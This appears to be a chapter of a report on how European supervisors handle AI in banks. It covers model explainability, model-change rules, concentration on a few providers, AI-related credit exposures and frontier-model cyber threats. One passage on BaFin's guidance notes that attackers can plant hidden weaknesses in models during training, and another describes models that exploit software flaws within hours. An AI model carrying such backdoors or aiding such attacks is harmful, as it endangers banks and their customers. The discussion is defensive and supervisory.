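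The authorities concluded that the existing rules were broadly sufficient, that banks must thoroughly justify adapting models frequently, and that the definition of a model change needed refining. They left explainability and adaptivity for further discussion. Most respondents agreed that the rules were sufficient, but this is weak evidence because they were mainly industry associations, banks, insurers, consultancies and technology companies, which seldom ask for more regulation. The authorities also largely excluded consumer protection and ethics from the exercise.

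### The ECB's expectations for machine learning in internal models

The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025, explaining that the industry had asked for clarity (ECB, 2025). It held online roundtables with banks in late 2024 instead of a public consultation, so there are no published responses to compare with the German ones. The current version of the guide, from June 2026, lists only one change, which is unrelated to machine learning (ECB, 2026).

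The guide explains how the ECB understands the EU's capital rules. It is not law, and the ECB states that the guide does not go beyond those rules. But a bank that wants the ECB's permission has a strong reason to follow the ECB's interpretation.

Unlike the German authorities, the ECB gives a working definition of machine learning: hard-to-explain models that have many parameters, capture highly non-linear relationships or need large amounts of data. This excludes linear and logistic regression, and the ECB later wanted the AI Act's rules on credit scoring to make the same distinction.

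#### Explaining the estimates

EU law requires estimates of credit risk to be plausible and intuitive. Where a machine-learning model makes this hard to judge, the ECB expects the bank to use explanatory tools that show how much each input contributes across all predictions and how much the key inputs contribute to any single prediction. It also expects the bank's validators, who check models independently of the people who build them, to review these tools at least once a year.

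This is close to what most German respondents wanted, because the bank does not have to explain every intermediate step. But some of them had said that such tools could only be applied to samples, whereas the ECB wants banks to be able to provide an explanation for each borrower. The explanation must also be good enough to act on. For example, a loan officer who wants to override a rating should first understand what produced it. If staff override a model's ratings very often, the ECB takes this as a strong sign that the model's design may be flawed.

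The ECB also expects banks to avoid needless complexity. A bank that uses many inputs has to justify them, and each should make economic sense to people who know the business. Better statistical performance alone may not be enough to justify an input.

#### Deciding when a model has changed

The ECB generally treats the first switch from a mainly traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning as a material change, which needs its permission. For later changes, the bank must write its own policy with clear criteria. But under EU law, a significant change in how a model ranks borrowers, or in how loans are distributed across risk grades, is material, and the bank may not split a material change into several smaller ones.

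Retraining therefore counts as a model change in some cases. If it moved many borrowers from a 2% grade to a 1.5% grade, it could well need approval even though the bank had not changed the algorithm. For models that update themselves, the bank has to justify the design and prevent material changes from taking effect automatically. It must also notice when small changes add up to a material one, which was the German authorities' concern in 2021. The ECB has given banks more guidance than the consultation did, but much still depends on how each bank words its policy and whether the ECB accepts it.

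#### Checking what a model has learned

Banks often use the same loan records twice, first to train a model that ranks borrowers and then to estimate the default rate in each risk grade. This is risky with machine learning, because a model can fit its training data so closely that it separates good borrowers from bad ones better in that data than among new customers. The estimated default rates are then too low for borrowers who look safe and too high for those who look risky. Suppose the safest grade had a default rate of 0.5% in the training data but has a rate of 1% among new customers. With the same 45% loss given default, the bank would expect to lose €22.50 on a €10,000 loan instead of €45. The ECB expects banks to assess and address this bias, and to test models on data from other borrowers and other periods.

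Other people must also be able to rebuild the model. If training involves randomness, the bank should store the "seeds" used to generate the random numbers. For some methods, it should also store the order of the training records, since changing the order can produce a different model.

All of this applies only to the models banks use to calculate required capital, whereas the German consultation covered a broader field. Most of the AI in a bank is not used for that calculation.

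### BaFin's advice on other AI systems

BaFin has never wanted to approve algorithms in general. It set out its misgivings in 2020 and published principles for the use of algorithms in decision-making in June 2021. Finextra's *BaFin sets out supervisory principles for big data and AI* describes principles for developing and using an algorithm, and overarching ones such as clear responsibilities and proper management of risks and outsourcing. During development, for instance, firms need sufficient checks and feedback loops. The principles are not law, and BaFin called them only a milestone. Banks are bound by the underlying legislation on governance and risk management.

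BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (December 2025) is guidance on the IT risks of AI. BaFin wrote it to help firms apply DORA, drawing partly on conversations with them. It states that the guidance is voluntary and sets no supervisory expectations, whereas DORA itself is binding. DORA makes the management body ultimately responsible for IT risk, requires its members to keep their knowledge up to date, and requires the firms addressed in the guidance to review their IT risk management framework at least once a year.

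BaFin treats an AI system as a combination of hardware and software, with the mathematical model counted as software. Firms must therefore include AI systems in their DORA framework, as they would any other system. BaFin finds a separate AI strategy useful, but the rules do not require one. The safeguards should suit the use, so a system that supports a critical function needs more of them than an assistant that staff fully supervise and that plays no part in decisions.

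BaFin points out that AI assistants now let departments outside IT write complex software, and that DORA's rules on skills and testing cover this software too. It also warns that attackers can plant hidden weaknesses in a model during training or steal models through insecure software libraries.

BaFin's guidance expressly excludes the model's method, data and validation. A bank could follow the guidance closely and still run a secure, well-documented system that makes bad predictions. For AI outside internal models, German supervisors have to address this risk through general risk management rules, supported by the 2021 principles.

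### What the ECB has found in banks

The ECB collects data every year on how the banks it directly supervises use new technologies. In September 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, said that more than 90% of these banks use AI tools and 85% use generative AI. Both figures also appear in the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). The share using generative AI is well above the 65% of insurers in EIOPA's survey, but the ECB counts only large banks. These percentages also do not measure how much a bank depends on AI, since a bank with one writing assistant counts the same as a bank that scores every borrower with machine learning.

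In 2025, the ECB held workshops with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that for both tasks the banks mainly use models based on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. They use neural networks mostly to detect fraud. The banks said that AI makes credit scoring more accurate, reduces defaults, and helps them stop fraud in real time with fewer manual reviews. But they struggled to quantify the financial benefit, a weakness that ECB inspectors have repeatedly found in banks' digital projects.

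None of the 13 banks let a model keep learning by itself after deployment, so this group had none of the self-updating models that worried BaFin and the Bundesbank in 2021. Most of the banks used explanatory tools, but they did not agree on what explainability means, and a few seemed not to fully understand how some of their models reached their results. About half had created special policies or committees for AI. Only a few reported effectively applying data management standards and adapting them to AI.

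Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample. The ECB also picked the banks from those already using AI in these areas, and relied on what they told it. These banks have little reason to dwell on their failures, so their admissions about data and transparency are probably more informative than their claims about accuracy.

Pedro Machado, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, was more critical in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech to a conference in Frankfurt on 24 February 2026 (Machado, 2026). He said that supervisors keep finding banks where responsibility for AI is split between IT, data scientists, business units and control functions, with nobody clearly accountable. He also said that banks needed better oversight by senior managers and stronger internal challenge. In his view, a bank does not truly control a model if it cannot explain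 the model's behaviour in terms useful for decisions.

Machado also argued that the ECB should care about bias, even though its mandate is to keep banks sound. Old loan data can contain structural biases, and a model that learns them may systematically underestimate the risk of some loans. The ECB can act on that as a matter of capital and pricing. Its power to act is much less clear when a biased model refuses good borrowers, because the bank may lose business but is not taking on more risk.

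In its supervisory priorities for 2026–28, the ECB places AI under operational resilience and IT. It plans to keep monitoring banks' use of AI in general and to look more closely at generative AI, which banks often buy from a few providers and cannot fully inspect.

### The case for a general ECB policy on AI

In late 2025, ECB Watch's newsletter article *AI Principles*, about an earlier speech by Machado, complained that the ECB had "taken its time" to form a view on AI in banking. Before the speech, the ECB had offered very general remarks and guidance on the narrow subject of internal models. The article welcomed the speech as a first set of principles, including that people must remain responsible for all decisions and that staff must be able to explain an AI system's recommendations.

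Machado drew partly on the ECB's own experience. Its supervisors use AI tools such as Delphi, which scans for risks, and Medusa, which helps with analysis, but staff still make the judgments. BaFin uses machine learning in its market surveillance to flag trades that may involve insider dealing or manipulation.

The ECB answers the criticism by saying that it is neutral about technology. "We do not supervise technologies," Machado said in February. The ECB supervises how banks use them, and governance rules already require clear responsibilities, independent challenge and internal audit, whatever software a bank runs. This approach has clear merits. A bank with nobody accountable for its credit model is breaking existing rules, and a detailed AI guide written in 2023 would have been little help with the systems banks use now.

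But the ECB's own findings weaken the argument that general rules are enough. It found that banks differ widely over what explainability means, and Machado himself said that AI brings changes banks cannot handle simply by expanding their existing frameworks. The ECB also wrote special expectations for internal models because banks wanted to know how general rules applied to machine learning. Banks face the same question with a loan-approval model or a customer chatbot. EIOPA, which has far weaker powers than the ECB, answered it in 2025 for most of the AI that insurers use.

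A short statement on accountability, explainability and data would probably be enough, and would go out of date more slowly than rules for particular systems. ECB Watch also hoped that the ECB would not be too prescriptive, since a credit-scoring system and a chatbot need different controls. According to the article, ECB officials were saying privately that supervisors would eventually require every bank to have a written AI policy.

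## Risks from AI to the financial system as a whole

Most supervision examines one firm at a time, so it can miss a weakness that many sound firms share. Suppose ten banks each run their own payment system, and each system fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in 10²⁰. If all ten then move to a single outside provider whose service fails on only 0.1% of days, each bank has a tenth as many outages. But about once every three years, all ten stop making payments on the same day, and customers cannot avoid the problem by using another bank.

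In a special feature of its *Financial Stability Review*, the ECB (2024) started with AI's benefits and risks for a single institution and asked how they could build up across the financial system. It named herding, reliance on a few providers and more sophisticated cyberattacks as dangers. But it described adoption by European financial firms as "in the early stages", according to Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024), so much of the analysis concerned what might happen later. By November 2026, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) listed AI valuations among the main risks, and two of its three special features were about AI.

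### Many firms, few providers

A few companies develop the most capable AI models, and financial firms often access them through a few cloud providers. A faulty update or security breach at one of these companies can therefore disrupt many firms at once. ECB researchers found that shared technology can expose institutions to common risks even when they use it for different tasks, as EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports. For example, if a bank uses a model to score borrowers and a fund manager uses the same model to summarise company reports, an outage would disrupt both.

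According to ECB data reported in EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), around one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a third party, and much of the banks' IT outsourcing goes to a few large companies outside the EU. Yet most major incidents had limited impact, and none has so far become systemic in the euro area banking system.

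These figures cover IT providers in general and do not measure how many banks would have to stop lending or making payments if one AI developer's service went down. That number depends on whether banks use the developer's model for critical work or for minor tasks such as drafting emails, and on how quickly they could replace it. The ECB suggests mapping IT supply chains to find common exposures, which implies that supervisors do not yet know all of them.

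Concentration also has benefits. The ECB says large providers may have privileged access to the most advanced models and the expertise to use them to protect their clients. In the example of the ten banks, this benefit is the drop in outages from 1% to 0.1% of days. A supervisor who pushed every bank towards a different small provider might reduce shared failures but cause many more separate ones.

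### Similar models, similar decisions

Firms can also behave alike without any provider failing. Suppose a fund manager's model recommends selling bank shares after a poor economic report. Other managers who use the same model, or models trained on much the same data, get the same advice at the same time. Their sales push the price down, which may lead the models to recommend selling more. The process is slower in lending. If many banks' models overestimate the risk of lending to restaurants, a sound restaurant that one bank turns away will have trouble borrowing from other banks too.

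Independent mistakes do less damage because they partly cancel out. Let *σ*² be the variance of each lender's error, a measure of how widely its estimates miss the truth, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two lenders' errors. With *n* lenders, the variance of their average error is

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If 100 lenders make unrelated errors, *ρ* is 0 and the result is 1% of a single lender's variance. If *ρ* is 0.5, the result is about 50%, and adding more lenders cannot bring it below 50%.

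Nobody has shown that AI is raising correlation (*ρ*) in European finance. *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a feature the ECB published in May 2024, says only that widespread adoption "may harbour the potential" for more herding and more closely correlated markets. The 2026 feature reports that about 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, some 6.5 percentage points more than a year earlier, but cautions that surveys of AI use differ in their definitions and questions. Counting users also cannot show whether their models agree.

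The ECB's 2025 workshops with 13 banks give some reason to doubt that AI will make banks' lending decisions too similar. Most of those banks used decision trees to score borrowers, but the same technique can produce different decisions if each bank trains its model on its own customers. The risk looks greater with general-purpose models, because every buyer gets a model with the same training. Supervisors could measure the similarity fairly directly by running the same invented loan applications through several banks' models.

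### Losses on AI-related shares and debt

Banks could also lose money on the AI boom, even if they use little AI. A fund with €950 million in AI-related shares and €50 million in cash would be worth €810 million if the shares fell by 20%. If investors then withdrew a tenth of that, the fund would need €81 million and, after using its cash, would have to sell €31 million of shares. When many funds sell at the same time, prices fall further and more investors withdraw. This hurts banks because they lend to such funds, take deposits from them and own some of the same securities.

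In its November 2024 review, the ECB raised the possibility of an AI-related bubble and of forced sales that would deepen a fall in prices (investingLive, *ECB sounds warning on "bubble" in AI stocks*, 2024). In a paper for an ESRB workshop, Kerbl (2025) examined five reports on AI in finance and found that none explored the financial consequences if AI failed to deliver the expected returns.

In November 2026 the ECB wrote that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms, which are also taking on more debt. Circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to judge. For example, a chip maker may invest in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. The chip maker's sales then rise even though no outside customer has paid.

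Euro area banks' direct AI-related lending looks modest. The ECB put it at about €62 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 1.2% of the banks' total committed corporate exposures. Losing a fifth of that lending would cost the banks about €12 billion, or roughly 0.24% of those exposures.

The true figure could be higher or lower than the estimated €62 billion. The estimate leaves out data centres that official statistics classify as real estate, as well as indirect lending. Indirect lending includes loans through special purpose vehicles, which are companies that investors set up to own a particular project and borrow for it. Developers often finance data centres this way, so the omission could be large. But the ECB identified borrowers by industry, and its categories include software developers and chip firms whose business may have little to do with AI.

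A narrower ECB count covers 165 important companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries. Banks had committed €24.3 billion to them by June 2026, excluding some financing booked outside the euro area, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). The companies had not yet drawn about €11 billion of this. They would be most likely to draw it when other lenders pulled back, so the banks' exposure could grow just as the loans became riskier.

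The ECB has also tested the effects of a severe shock to private credit, meaning loans by funds and other non-banks. It found "limited" direct losses for euro area financial institutions, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The ECB added that private credit could become a more serious source of risk if exposures grew quickly and AI earnings disappointed.

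The evidence that banks could bear their direct losses is fairly good. The size of the indirect losses is much more speculative, because it depends on how many funds sell at once and which banks have lent to them. For now, the ECB advises keeping banks' existing capital buffers in place. Authorities can release these buffers in a crisis, which helps banks absorb losses without cutting lending sharply.

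### Cyberattacks with frontier AI models

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Mythos, a model so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Two months later the ESRB's General Board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). On 7 July the ESRB published a formal warning.

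The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) explains the danger largely in terms of the time available to repair software flaws. A software maker often gets 90 days to repair a newly found flaw before the finder makes it public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, whereas frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. The models will probably also find many more flaws. Banks test each repair, or "patch", before installing it because a bad patch can cause an outage. If too many urgent patches arrive together, a bank has to choose between leaving some flaws unpatched and testing less. Many banks run the same operating systems and open-source components, so they could all face this choice in the same week.

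Defenders can use the models too, but the ESRB expects this to help only gradually over the next few years. In the meantime, attackers have an advantage because they do not have to keep a payment system running or satisfy a regulator. trend's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026) reports that the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, made a similar argument in November, saying that financial firms may face higher costs and tighter restrictions when they use AI for defence.

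Gardó, Klaus, Pistorius and Wendelborn found in the ECB's feature on AI and cybersecurity that Chinese models matched the American model Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tasks within four months of its release, though only the most advanced models could handle the harder ones. Many of the Chinese models are cheap, and anyone can download and modify them. Restricting access to an American model therefore gives defenders months rather than years to prepare.

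The evidence on actual attacks is weaker. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reports that the researchers' database covers publicly reported attacks that are political or involve critical infrastructure, and leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money. Its operators also widened the criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise. Malicious actions caused only a small share of major incidents at banks. The case for urgency therefore rests mainly on the models' abilities, which is reasonable because the aim is to act before a systemic attack happens.

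#### What the authorities asked banks to do

The ECB wrote to the chief executives of all significant institutions on the day of the ESRB's warning. Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October, with concrete measures, resources, named responsibilities and deadlines. In the short term, banks should:

- protect systems that outsiders can reach through the internet, including third-party software;
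- prepare to install more patches, more often;
- improve their monitoring and detection of attacks;
- check whether their IT providers are ready for faster patching.

In the longer term, banks should replace obsolete technology, divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and practise recovering from large attacks. Buch also told banks to promptly address relevant weaknesses that supervisors had already found, such as those from the 2024 cyber-resilience stress test. This may be the most useful request, because the weaknesses are already known. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027.

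At the time, euro area banks had no access to Mythos, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). They had to plan for attacks using Mythos and similar AI models without being able to test Mythos, the best-known one, on their own systems.

On 31 July the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities (the ESAs) addressed the wider financial sector in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), which groups their advice under prevention, detection and management. Prevention starts with a complete, current inventory of a firm's IT, because firms cannot patch software they have lost track of. For detection, the ESAs want firms to move from periodic checks to continuous monitoring. Management includes secure backups and plans for several systems failing together, because many existing plans are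 based on only one failing. The examples in the annex add no legal requirements, and a small insurer can do less than a large bank.

On 9 November the ECB was still assessing the banks' plans and had reported no findings. It intends to compare the plans and share good practices with the industry. The plans only set out what banks have promised, so it will take later tests and inspections to establish whether they patch faster.

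### How DORA reaches outside providers

A bank remains responsible for the IT services it buys, and an insurer remains responsible for AI from an outside developer. DORA adds direct oversight of the most important providers. The ESAs can designate a provider as critical after considering how badly its failure would disrupt finance, how much important firms rely on it and how easily they could replace it. One of the three ESAs then becomes its lead overseer.

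The lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. A provider that refuses to supply information risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations do not bind the provider, but if it ignores them, the supervisors of its financial customers can, as a last resort, order those customers to stop using the service.

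AI developers can count as critical providers under DORA, because it covers continuing digital services and makes no exception for AI. The first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is both a cloud company and a developer of leading AI models. But when a bank rents one company's model through another company's cloud, the cloud company's lead overseer does not automatically oversee the model's developer. If banks download a model and run it on their own servers, its developer probably falls outside this oversight, because it provides no continuing service.

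The ESAs update the list every year. In July they reported that they had asked relevant critical providers, which they did not name, how they were handling the risks from frontier models. The ESAs used the answers to plan their oversight for 2027, when they expect examinations to cover these risks.

### Dependence on providers outside the EU

In their feature on AI adoption, the ECB's researchers called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. With better data, supervisors could see which firms share a model, compare those firms' decisions and trace the loans that the €62 billion estimate misses. Stronger oversight would help mainly with failures at providers.

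The main difficulty is that the leading AI developers are outside the EU. DORA partly addresses this by allowing financial firms to use a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. But EU overseers can inspect the provider's premises abroad only if the provider consents and the foreign authorities do not object. They also cannot make a foreign government allow the export of a model. If access ended, the EU's strongest sanction, telling banks to stop using the service, would have no effect.

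The ESRB therefore wants measures that give the EU adequate access to new frontier models. It warns against giving access only to certain countries or types of institution, because this would help fragment the EU's single market in finance. It has also called for more European capacity, expertise and "strategic autonomy" (Roux, *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns*, 2026). The ECB estimates that raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030 would take roughly €1.3 trillion of investment (EconoTimes, *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance*, 2026). Most of the capacity would still be outside Europe, and computing power alone does not produce a leading model.

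Downloadable models are a cheaper but more limited safeguard against losing a foreign vendor. A bank that runs one on its own servers can keep using it if the vendor fails or withdraws. Such a model may be some months behind the best, and the bank would have to check it for hidden weaknesses. It would probably be good enough for reading invoices or answering routine questions during an outage.
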